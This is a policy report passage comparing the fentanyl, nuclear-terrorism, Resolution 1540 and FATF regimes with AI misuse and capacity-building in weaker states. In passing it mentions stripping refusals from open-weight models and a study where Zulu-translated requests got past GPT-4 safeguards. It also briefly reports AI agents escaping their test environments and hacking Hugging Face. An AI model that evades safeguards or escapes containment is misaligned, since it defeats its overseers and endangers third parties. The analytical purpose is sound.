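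American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, and to a provisional 37,393 in 2025. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions among drug users. They suggest that a major supply disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", sharply reduced deaths. Canada's deaths fell at about the same time under very different drug policies, which suggests a common cause.

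However, the disruption began in mid- or late 2023, around the time of the San Francisco meeting or before it, and roughly a year before China controlled 4-AP. Neither the meeting nor the new controls could have started a fall that was already under way, though quieter Chinese enforcement might have. Liu also warns that China's role is not settled, since wider access to overdose antidotes, better treatment and conflict among the cartels may all have helped. The episode is fairly good evidence that cutting supply near its source can save lives, but weak evidence that a summit agreement did so. Few other countries could enforce chemical controls on this scale, according to a University of Maryland summary of the research (Driscoll 2026, *Study*).

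Common safeguards on the AI models that companies sell roughly resemble China's ban on the finished drug. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals is in a similar position to the Mexican groups, who buy the ingredients and complete the last step themselves.

### A nuclear initiative with two founders

The United States and Russia launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in July 2006. Thirteen countries adopted its eight principles that October, and 86 had joined ten years later (Erästö and Herbach, 2016, *Ten Years of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*). The principles include guarding nuclear material, denying terrorists a safe haven and preparing for an attack. To join, a government endorsed the principles in a letter, and the American and Russian co-chairs then had to agree to admit it. Members accepted no binding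 duties, and the initiative did not cover military stocks.

Members mainly gained practice. The initiative had held more than 80 activities by June 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anti-Nuclear Terrorism Initiative Turns 10* (2016). At an Australian exercise in 2012, 79 delegates from 24 countries practised sharing information about smuggled material. In 2015, the Netherlands staged a mock trial so that scientists could practise giving nuclear evidence in court. In the hypothetical attack on a Texas power grid, police in the third country would need similar practice with a seized computer.

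Nobody measured whether members became safer. Attendance figures exist for only about half of the training events and exercises, and those events drew 19 countries on average. Of the 30 countries that hosted events, 25 had also attended the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, which means that much of the activity took place in countries that already cared about the problem. Thirteen members ratified the main treaty on protecting nuclear material after 2006, but Erästö and Herbach could not tell whether membership had led them to do so.

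The experts interviewed for the review were mostly positive. Matthew Bunn of Harvard said that the exercises had exposed weaknesses in emergency response and helped to fix them. But he thought that the initiative paid too little attention to preventing theft. It concentrated on detecting missing material, tracing its origin and responding to an attack. Several officials were content to leave the guarding of nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The foreign ministries of two member states, the Netherlands and Finland, commissioned the review, and some interviewees had worked in the initiative, so their praise deserves a little caution.

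The United States and Russia, which founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, at first kept running it together despite their disputes. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia refused further American help in securing nuclear material on its territory, and in 2016 it withdrew from an agreement on disposing of plutonium, as Grajewski (2024) describes in *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order*. Joint work on the initiative continued through both events. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led the initiative to pause all official meetings "until further notice", according to *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank. The profile, which the think tank maintained until April 2026, records no later meeting.

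A partnership of about 90 states lost its official meetings because two of them had stopped talking to each other. Its members included China, India, Britain and France, which had their own reasons to fear nuclear terrorism. They kept whatever skills and contacts they had gained, but the shared programme stopped for them too. Grajewski finds that before 2022 Moscow often kept nonproliferation separate from its other disputes with the West, and that it has since deliberately linked them. Xi and Trump could be tempted to do the same in a crisis over Taiwan, as the suspension of the drug talks in 2022 illustrates.

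Washington regarded its earlier programme to secure Russian nuclear sites as a success, but many Russians saw it as proof of their country's decline. Their resentment sometimes impeded the work, and in 2012 Moscow declined to renew the underlying agreement. The programme is a warning to donors that a government may accept equipment and training while it is weak and still object to the relationship that comes with them.

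### Resolution 1540 and the limits of a legal duty

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had sold nuclear technology to several governments. The United States negotiated the text with the other four permanent members before the ten elected members took part, but the resolution binds every UN member. Each government must refuse to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make such activity a crime, and control the relevant materials, borders and exports.

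A committee of the Council's 15 members, with a small group of experts, monitors what governments do. It asks each government for a report and records the country's laws in a standard table. First reports were due within six months, but by the committee's count, 129 governments had reported by April 2006, 176 by 2016 and 185 by 2022. It took 18 years to get reports from nearly every country. The committee cannot inspect laboratories or punish anyone. Its tables show which laws exist, and they list fewer controls on biological materials than on nuclear or chemical ones. Extra help from AI causes the most concern when it involves biological materials.

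Weaker states that need, say, port scanners or a law on pathogens can send the committee a request for assistance, which it passes to governments and organisations that have offered help. The committee has no aid budget, so nothing happens unless a donor takes an interest. Many requests have been too general for donors to act on, and donors often prefer to choose partners through their own programmes. The committee has also had trouble finding out what happened to the requests it passed on. In 2016, twelve years after imposing the duty, the Security Council was still working out how poor countries would get the means to meet it. It told the committee to match requests with donors better, and the African Union held a conference that year where governments with requests could meet donors directly.

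Legal duties also fail where a government has lost control of its territory. The Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria in 2015 and 2016. The resolution bound both countries, but neither governed the places where the group operated. Nobody can say how many attempts the resolution prevented, because a group that never finds a supplier may leave no trace.

The resolution outlasted the dispute that stopped the nuclear initiative. In November 2022, nine months after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and Russia both voted to extend the committee for ten years. The resolution's duties would have remained in force even without the extension. But the committee works by consensus, so a single hostile member can slow it down.

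### A small club that binds outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has much more power over governments that did not help write its rules. Seven rich countries created it in Paris in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other states, to fight money laundering. It began to target terrorist financing as well after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It now has 40 recommendations, and most countries apply them through regional bodies modelled on the FATF.

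Officials from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and how well it uses them. If the results are poor, the government normally gets a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF agrees a plan with the government and puts the country on a public "grey list" until inspectors have visited and confirmed the changes. The FATF also keeps a shorter "black list" and calls for countermeasures against the worst cases, such as North Korea.

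The FATF cannot fine a country, and its grey list does not oblige anyone to stop doing business with the countries on it. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries still made terrorist financing a crime, in the form the FATF requires, faster than comparable unlisted ones. Morse, a political scientist, argues that this happens because banks treat the list as a warning. They ask more questions about payments from a listed country, charge more or move their money elsewhere, and local banks then press their own government to change the law. The FATF moved Thailand to a more serious list in February 2012. Thailand's parliament passed the missing laws the next year, and the FATF removed the country from the list that June.

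This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that outside pressure changed what governments did. But the FATF decides whom to list, and it may choose governments that are already close to acting. Morse also measured new laws, not how much money terrorists raised. The FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had adequate laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but rated most countries much lower on whether these worked in practice.

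Burkina Faso left the Financial Action Task Force's grey list in October 2025 even though armed groups controlled large parts of the country and raised money there. The listing may well have improved the country's banks and courts, but it could not restore the government's control of its territory.

The method can be expensive for poor countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a listed country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Countries often have other problems when the FATF lists them, which may explain some of that fall.

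A small economy is particularly likely to lose banking services when the FATF lists it. Suppose a bank in New York earns $200,000 a year by handling dollar payments for banks in a small African country. After the listing, the New York bank has to spend $150,000 a year on extra checks and expects to pay an average of $100,000 a year in fines for mistakes. It would lose $50,000 a year by staying, so it closes the accounts, even if nobody has laundered money through them. If the same business in a larger country earned $5 million a year, the bank would keep it. Once the accounts close, migrants who send money home to the small country have to use channels that cost more or are harder for the police to watch.

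Some governments have also used rules against terrorist financing to harass charities and critics. The FATF began to study these side effects in 2021. In 2024 it changed its criteria so that it would review the least developed countries less often and give them more time. Technical help comes mostly from the IMF, the World Bank and the regional bodies, and a listed government has a strong reason to use it. The FATF creates demand for assistance, which Resolution 1540 has mostly failed to do, but it does so by threatening people who had little influence over their government's laws.

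### Which nuclear safeguards carry over to AI

In the collection by Chan and colleagues, Zheng Lefeng explains how the nuclear regime came to restrain non-state actors even though its main treaty was about states. Zheng credits strict control of materials and technology, duties making governments responsible for companies and individuals on their territory, and a norm among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng does not think these can be applied directly to AI, which is cheap, commercial and widely available. Parts of them still apply, however, and they do not all fail for the same reason.

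Of the methods used in earlier agreements, control of materials applies least well to AI. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so a shortfall of that size at a plant is a serious warning to inspectors. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to detect. Governments can count the large collections of chips that companies use to train frontier models, but not the consumer hardware that would be enough for most AI-generated fraud.

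Physical control still works at two points. Before a company releases a model, the weights sit on a limited number of servers, which the company can guard somewhat as a nuclear plant guards plutonium. Governments can also control the sale of ingredients for biological and chemical weapons. The fentanyl case suggests they will have to keep updating the list of controlled ingredients, because suppliers look for substitutes that are not yet on it.

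Duties on governments transfer best to AI because they do not require anyone to count models. A government can require AI companies to test before release, hosting companies to keep records and sellers of genetic material to screen their customers. Resolution 1540 already applies to a group that uses AI to make a biological weapon, because it covers the weapon whatever tools the group used. It does not cover AI-assisted fraud or most hacking, which governments deal with through cybercrime treaties. Carrying out these duties is harder, because it depends on capable government offices, and the countries with the weakest offices have had the most trouble getting help.

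The norm against nuclear terrorism partly carries over to AI-enabled threats. Governments that reject nuclear terrorism have the same reasons to reject an AI-assisted plague, and few would openly shelter the people responsible. Governments agree much less about hacking, which many of them practise or tolerate. There is no agreement that publishing a capable AI model is wrong, and many researchers and companies consider doing so a public service. Even a strong norm mainly influences governments that might supply or protect terrorists, and does little to discourage a lone attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible.

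The three supports also reinforced one another in the nuclear case. Erästö and Herbach note that the eight countries with the largest stocks of bomb-usable material all belonged to the nuclear initiative. Duties and norms that those eight accepted would cover most of the danger. The United States and China are in a similar position with a frontier model, but only until someone publishes its weights.

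### Starting with two states

None of the four efforts began with every country taking part, though they developed differently afterward. The Security Council's five permanent members shaped Resolution 1540 before other countries joined in, and the FATF's founders wrote rules that nearly every country later accepted. Starting an AI agreement with the United States and China would therefore be quite normal.

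Two governments can act fast when one of them controls what needs to change. China passed its fentanyl law within months, while the reports under Resolution 1540 took years. But the law applied only in China, and neither government had prepared for how traffickers would adapt. A better deal would have named the likely substitutes and included Mexico and India from the start. An equivalent AI agreement would include the countries where hosting companies operate and those where other developers are close to the frontier, before attackers turn to them.

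The nuclear initiative gained many members because joining was voluntary, but most of them asked little of one another. The FATF got non-members to do much more because banks everywhere want access to dollars and euros. Washington and Beijing have some similar influence over AI because companies in other countries want their chips, cloud services and closed models. They could make access depend on safeguards against misuse. But, much as a grey listing does, this could cut off a poor country's hospitals and businesses along with any criminals who do not already have an open-weight model.

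The cases also suggest that founders should not be able to halt the whole arrangement. The FATF carried on after suspending Russia in February 2023 because its reviews and its list did not depend on any one member, whereas the nuclear initiative depended on two. If other countries can report AI incidents to one another, request evidence and train together without going through Washington or Beijing, they would lose only one channel if those two stopped cooperating.

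### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

China gave up very little when it banned illegal fentanyl in 2019. Its legal exports of fentanyl medicines came to less than ten kilograms in 2023, according to official figures that Liu cites. Beijing moved much more slowly on precursors, which also have legitimate industrial uses. AI models matter far more to both countries' economies and armed forces than either kind of chemical does to China's, so the speed of the 2019 law is a poor guide to how soon either government would restrict its own AI companies.

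AI also changes faster than any of these arrangements did. China needed more than four years to control 4-AP, and the FATF reviews a typical country about once a decade. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only three to seven months. An agreement that named particular models or abilities would be out of date before most members had passed a law.

The success of AI cooperation would also be harder to measure. Officials could track the fentanyl trade through seizures, purity and deaths, but they still disagree about what China's actions achieved. Misuse of AI models can't be tracked through customs seizures, and many victims of fraud or hacking never learn whether the attacker used AI. The rarest and worst attacks would present much the same problem as nuclear terrorism, where nobody can prove why no attack has happened.

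None of the four cases combined firm duties with enough money and staff for weak states to fulfil them, which is what many advocates of capacity-building want. Resolution 1540 imposed duties, but help in meeting them was unreliable. The nuclear initiative offered training and imposed no duties. The FATF came closest, but it relied on other institutions for most of the help. The disappointing results of the four cases in weak states therefore do not prove that a properly funded programme would fail.

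## What capacity-building consists of, and whether it works

A well-funded programme for weaker states would have to pay for several different services. A hospital hit by ransomware needs someone to call, a prosecutor needs evidence that a court will accept, and a health ministry needs a laboratory that can identify an unfamiliar virus. Different offices run these services, which interrupt an attack at different stages.

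| Task | What outsiders supply | Who runs it | Stage it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response and patching | Equipment, training, warnings about flaws | A national response team | Striking and response |
| Digital forensics and prosecution | Laboratories, courses, help with laws | Police and prosecutors | Response, and the attacker's next attempt |
| Screening of DNA orders | Software, lists of dangerous sequences | DNA suppliers and a regulator | Getting materials |
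| Laboratory oversight and disease surveillance | Laboratories, training, reporting systems | Health and agriculture ministries | Getting materials (oversight) and response (surveillance) |
| Testing AI models | Training, computing power, model access | An AI institute or university | Getting a model and planning |

### Response teams

A computer security incident response team takes reports of intrusions, warns other likely targets and helps victims recover. Between 2013 and 2023, the World Bank provided $250 million in financing and $20 million in grants for cyber projects in 64 countries, an average of about $4.2 million per country (World Bank, 2025).

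In Ghana, this support helped a group of three civil servants grow into an authority with more than 100 staff. People have used its contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. Bhutan's team handled about 1,200 incidents between 2016 and 2023, about three a week. In Bangladesh, the team for government systems resolved 70% of reported incidents within two hours.

These are the World Bank's figures for its own projects, and they measure how much work was done rather than how much harm it prevented. A team can close most of its cases quickly and still miss a serious one. In 2023 a government website in Bangladesh exposed the personal details of millions of citizens, and a foreign researcher found the leak by accident.

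### Evidence for a court

To convict an attacker, investigators have to copy a phone or server without altering it, record who handled the copy and explain the result to a judge. Nearly all the African police agencies INTERPOL surveyed lacked adequate tools for this.

Better tools do not help investigators obtain evidence held in another country. An American government review found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request for records. A company may delete its server logs long before that. An urgent request to preserve the logs can prevent this, but someone in the victim's country has to know which company to ask and exactly what to ask for.

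Governments can also use forensic tools for repression. Norway paid for Cellebrite phone-extraction equipment for Serbia as part of a package to help the country prepare for European Union membership. Amnesty International reported in *A Digital Prison* (2024) that the Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on the phones of journalists and activists. Donors can insist that a judge approve each search, but this protects people only where judges are independent. Teaching a hospital to restore its backups carries much less risk of enabling repression.

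### Screening DNA orders

Researchers can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is real and has a plausible use for the DNA. A specialist then reviews any order that looks suspicious. Free screening software exists, so much of the cost is the specialist's time.

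On November 5, 2026, the American government made its voluntary guidance on synthetic DNA mandatory for some buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. They do not cover machines already in laboratories or sequences shorter than 50 base pairs. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that an attacker could evade the rules by splitting an order among suppliers. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is not assured enough funding for the work. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to include them.

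Voluntary screening has performed badly in at least one test. In 2023, Esvelt and two colleagues ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. AI makes screening harder because design tools can produce a protein that may work like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many such designs. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

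Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and each of these catches a dangerous order nine times in ten, an attacker who picks a supplier at random fails 72% of the time. But if the attacker can place three such orders, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. An attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen will succeed the first time, which is why Monrad and colleagues also want attackers to remain uncertain.

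Screening is therefore much more useful if suppliers report refused orders to one another and to the police, though a report is worth little if the local police have nobody who can assess it.

### Laboratories and outbreaks

Laboratory oversight means licensing places that keep dangerous pathogens, controlling who can enter them, and inspecting what they store. Disease surveillance starts after a release, when a clinic notices unusual cases, a laboratory identifies the cause, and officials trace anyone exposed.

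In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that preparing adequately for pandemics worldwide would cost about $31 billion a year, including $10.5 billion in new international funding. Few governments would spend that much only to guard against the small chance of an AI-assisted attack. But the same clinics and laboratories deal with natural outbreaks every year, so governments don't have to justify the whole cost by the risk of an attack.

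Nigeria's response to Ebola in 2014 shows how such investments can help. A traveller brought the virus to Lagos that July, during the West African epidemic. Health officials used staff and methods from an emergency centre built to fight polio, traced nearly 900 contacts and ended the outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths.

The Nigerian case is also partial evidence against the objection that aid is too slow to keep up with AI. A response team or laboratory can take three years to set up, so a country that starts now will still be exposed for the first few years. But people who know how to trace contacts or restore a network remain useful when the threat changes.

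### Testing AI models

Few countries could copy Britain's AI Security Institute, whose predecessor received an initial £100 million in 2023. At that year's exchange rate, this was almost half of what the World Bank provided for cyber projects in 64 countries over a decade. A smaller team could still contribute language skills that the large institutes lack. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, 2023) found that the model's safeguards failed for 53% of 520 harmful requests translated into Zulu, but for only about 1% of them in English. Developers have had three years to improve these safeguards, and testers who speak Zulu can check whether they have.

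If the testers find a weakness in a closed model, its developer can fix it for all users, but if the weakness is in an open-weight model already in circulation, the testers can only warn local banks and hospitals.

### Measuring the gap

The broadest comparison of cyber capacity is the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. It covers 194 countries and scores them on laws, technical bodies, strategies, training and cooperation. It found national response teams in 89% of high-income countries but only 46% of low-income ones. The average score rose 27% from the previous edition, to 65.7 out of 100. The next edition is due in late 2027.

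The index records whether a measure exists, not how well it works, and other figures are less encouraging. According to the World Bank, FIRST, an association of response teams, found at least one working team in only 15 of 48 sub-Saharan African countries in 2024. ITU reports that only 0.43% of African providers had adopted DNSSEC, which helps stop attackers from sending people to false web addresses. Even in Europe the figure was just 11%, so a good score does not mean that basic protections are common.

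Health assessments have similar weaknesses. Governments score themselves each year on the capacities that WHO's rules require. In WHO's voluntary Joint External Evaluation, visiting experts check a country's claims and score areas such as surveillance and laboratory safety from 1 to 5. NTI and Johns Hopkins University developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scores 195 countries using public information, and the average in 2021 was 38.9 out of 100.

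A more direct measure is how quickly a country reacts to real outbreaks. Under the "7-1-7" target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one day and complete the first steps of its response within another seven. A government can raise its index score by passing a law, but the law will help it meet this target only if people carry it out.

### A small team and 100,000 flaws

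CVE is a public catalogue that assigns numbers to software flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. Another count was 97,664. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws.

At that rate, about 2,200 flaws appear each week, and attackers exploit about 31 of them. Suppose a national team has five analysts who can each spend 30 hours a week on this work, or 150 hours in total. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to read about a flaw and decide whether it matters, the team can cover 600 a week.

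| How the team works | Flaws read per week | Exploited flaws found | Hours left for patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 600 | About 8 | 0 |
| Known exploited flaws first | 31 | 31 | About 142 |

A team that reads vulnerability reports in the order they arrive spends all its time on them and misses three quarters of the flaws that attackers use. Ranking the reports by severity score may not help enough, because the score measures how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone is using it. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends also considering evidence of exploitation, which systems are exposed and how much the organisation depends on them. A team that does not know what software its hospitals run cannot do this, so an inventory of that software may help it more than another detection tool.

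Suppose that ten of the 31 flaws affect software used in the country, that 40 organisations use each program, and that getting one organisation to install a fix takes half an hour of calls and advice. The work would take 200 hours a week, but the team has only 142. An AI model that did all the reading would free up eight hours and still leave the team 50 hours short.

A tool that discovered another 100 flaws a week would make things worse, because the analysts would need 25 hours to assess them and, at the usual rate, only one or two would ever be exploited. Automatic updates would help. If half of the organisations received fixes that way, the team's work would fall from 200 hours to 100, which it could manage.

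Writing the fixes is also slow. Through Project Glasswing, launched in April, Anthropic has used its models to search widely used open-source software for security flaws. By early November the project's public ledger contained 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) notes that 217 of these were marked fixed and that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. In the eight weeks before the last update, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

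Part of the delay comes from checking candidate flaws. As of October, Anthropic had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company now offers projects direct scans, which leaves more of the checking to volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

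The ledger probably makes progress look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Replying to VulnCheck in *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data on which flaws attackers exploit, so it has a commercial interest in the view that finding more flaws will not solve the problem. Even so, Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is people rather than models.

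Relying on lists of known exploited flaws also has a drawback, because a flaw is listed only after an attacker has used it on someone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes this year's rise in exploitation mainly to attackers who quickly build exploits for flaws that already have patches. A national team therefore has to act within days on flaws in the systems it cares about most, even before anyone reports an attack.

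### What the evaluations found

*Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, by Creese, Dutton and colleagues, is the largest study of whether cyber capacity helps, covering 73 countries. For 42 of them, reviewers held about ten group discussions with officials, companies, police and others. The other 31, in Latin America and the Caribbean, answered questionnaires. On a scale of 1 to 5, the countries averaged 1.67, and 58 scored below 2.

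Creese and colleagues then compared countries while controlling for wealth, the number of internet users and the share of people online. In a country one point higher on the scale, the unlicensed share of software, which often does not receive security updates, was 18 percentage points lower. Its businesses and government also used digital technology more.

The result for actual attacks was much weaker. For each one-point increase, the share of computers encountering malicious software was 5 percentage points lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points lower to 5 points higher. Only 41 countries had data, and all of it came from computers running Microsoft's security products.

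The study does not show that aid caused any of the benefits, because it compared countries at a single point in time, and a competent government may both build a good response team and enforce software licences. A one-point difference on the scale is also large, about twice the typical variation between the countries. The best reading is that capacity is associated with safer habits, but its effect on attacks remains unproven. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which developed the scale, acknowledges in its *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that funders apply them inconsistently.

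The United States and Britain had the two highest scores in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, but both suffered very high death rates from COVID-19. In *Epidemiology & Infection* (2020), Najmul Haider and colleagues compared countries' scores on the index and in WHO's external evaluations with reported deaths per million up to July 2020. The two sets of scores agreed closely with each other (a correlation of 0.82), but both had a weak positive correlation with deaths (0.31 and 0.37), meaning that countries rated as better prepared had, if anything, slightly more reported deaths.

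Rich countries have older populations and more international travellers, and they count deaths more completely, so this result does not mean that preparation causes deaths. In *BMJ Global Health* (2023), Jorge Ledesma and colleagues instead used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores did better. Several of them had worked on the index and so had an interest in the result, but their measure of deaths is the better one. The American result still shows that a country can have excellent laboratories and use them badly, and an index cannot be used to predict whether a president will listen to the health ministry.

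### When donor and recipient want different things

Some of the most discouraging evidence comes from military aid. In *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (2018), Stephen Biddle, Julia Macdonald and Ryan Baker explain why American efforts to train foreign armies often disappoint. The United States usually wants an army that can defeat insurgents, but the recipient's leaders may be more afraid of a coup, which a capable and independent army could carry out. Such leaders appoint loyal officers over good ones and use the equipment to reward supporters. American officials cannot observe everything the recipient does, and they cannot credibly threaten to stop the aid if they need the partner. Biddle and colleagues conclude that small programmes usually achieve little, and that even modest gains require close supervision and firm conditions.

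In Iraq, for example, the United States spent more than $20 billion on the country's security forces, but in June 2014 several divisions collapsed around Mosul when a much smaller Islamic State force attacked.

The problem is probably less severe for much of the help discussed here. Almost every government wants its hospitals to work and its epidemics to end, so donor and recipient mostly agree about patching and disease surveillance. They are more likely to disagree about police work. Where officials take money from the owners of scam compounds, training police in digital forensics will not lead to many raids. Donors could therefore attach few conditions to aid for response teams and clinics, and strict ones to police equipment.

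Barmpaliou and Pawlak (2025) explain in *Between Ambition and Pragmatism* that the ministry paying for a cyber project often shapes its subject, region and method. A foreign ministry may favour allies, while a police agency may favour cases that affect its own citizens. Diplomats, police and engineers also run separate projects without combining their knowledge. The gap in capacity between countries is widening even though aid has grown.

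Funding can also stop abruptly. USAID, the American aid agency that helped lead a cybersecurity partnership across the US government, closed in 2025. *Lessons Learned* (2020), from the GFCE, a forum that coordinates cyber aid, finds that projects work better when donor and recipient have a long relationship.

Staff turnover is one reason long commitments matter. Suppose a donor trains four analysts a year and a quarter of the team leaves each year for better pay. The team has about nine people after three years and would eventually level off at 16, when four leave each year and four replace them. If the donor stops after three years and the government can train only one analyst a year, the team shrinks towards four. An analyst who moves to a local bank still protects people in the country, but one who moves to London usually does not. Higher salaries would therefore sometimes be a better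 use of aid than more courses, though many donors prefer not to pay salaries indefinitely.

### Help that needs little local capacity

Some protection can reach people whose governments are weak or uninterested. A software company can turn on automatic updates and two-step login for all its customers, and ship devices without a shared default password, without a ministry having to decide which flaws to fix first. These changes would probably have hindered the attacker behind the 2026 firewall intrusions.

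Automatic updates reach fewer people where unlicensed software is common. Unlicensed copies made up 69% of installed software on average in the countries for which Creese and colleagues had figures, though most of the figures were from around a decade ago. Companies could send security fixes to unlicensed copies as well. Customers would have one less reason to pay, but unpatched copies would no longer endanger everyone else. Hospitals also run old machines whose manufacturers no longer issue fixes, and someone on site has to replace or isolate them.

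DNA suppliers can likewise refuse a dangerous order from a country that has no screening law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules on market access may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This would work for companies that sell to the United States, but attackers would look for a supplier that serves only its home market and so lacks this incentive to screen.

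Countries can also borrow specialists. In 2023 Australia announced teams that Pacific governments can call in during a cyber crisis. For a state with 20,000 inhabitants, this makes more sense than keeping a full response team for an attack that may come once in ten years. The teams still need a local official who notices the attack, calls them promptly and has the authority to let them into the network.

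## Which multilateral bodies exist, and what they can deliver

Several international bodies now work on AI or cybercrime, but governments founded most of the AI bodies for purposes other than stopping criminals and terrorists. States need donors to help with their response teams, and prosecutors need a treaty or a cooperative counterpart to get records from a server abroad.

| Body | Members | Main task | Money | Powers |
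|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Yearly discussion | No aid fund | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly review of the evidence | No aid fund | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 36 states had signed by July 31, 2026 | AI cooperation and governance | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the EU | Secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals | $3 million to $150 million in planned grants | None |
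| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members | Better tests of AI models | Each member pays for its own institute | None |
| Budapest Convention | About 80 states | Cybercrime laws and evidence | Training paid for by donors | Binding duties |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | More than 60 signed in October 2025 | Cybercrime laws and evidence | Voluntary contributions | Binding once 40 states ratify |

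### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. The dialogue has no aid fund. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN lacks the authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments.

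Its main product so far is an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which they released on September 8. An extract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI can help development if countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
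- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone.

None of these is directly about criminals or terrorists. The third comes closest, since many people who use AI to abuse children are non-state actors.

The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

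The panel can reduce misuse only indirectly, by giving governments without a testing office a free and fairly neutral account of which threats are real. It has also started to publish short briefs between its annual reports. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), one of these describes how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face. That incident involved a company losing control of its own system, so a similar brief on what criminals can do with downloadable models would be more useful to a small country's police.

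### What governments asked for

The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. ITU reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments' statements make it fairly clear what kind of capacity they had in mind, which the ranking does not show.

The Group of 77 is the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and it often speaks jointly with China. In Geneva it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group of 77 (2026) asked for permanent capacity-building programmes, voluntary financing, a dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. It wanted help for universities, research centres and regulators, among others. In the statement, the group supported "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI but did not mention crime, cyberattacks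 or terrorism.

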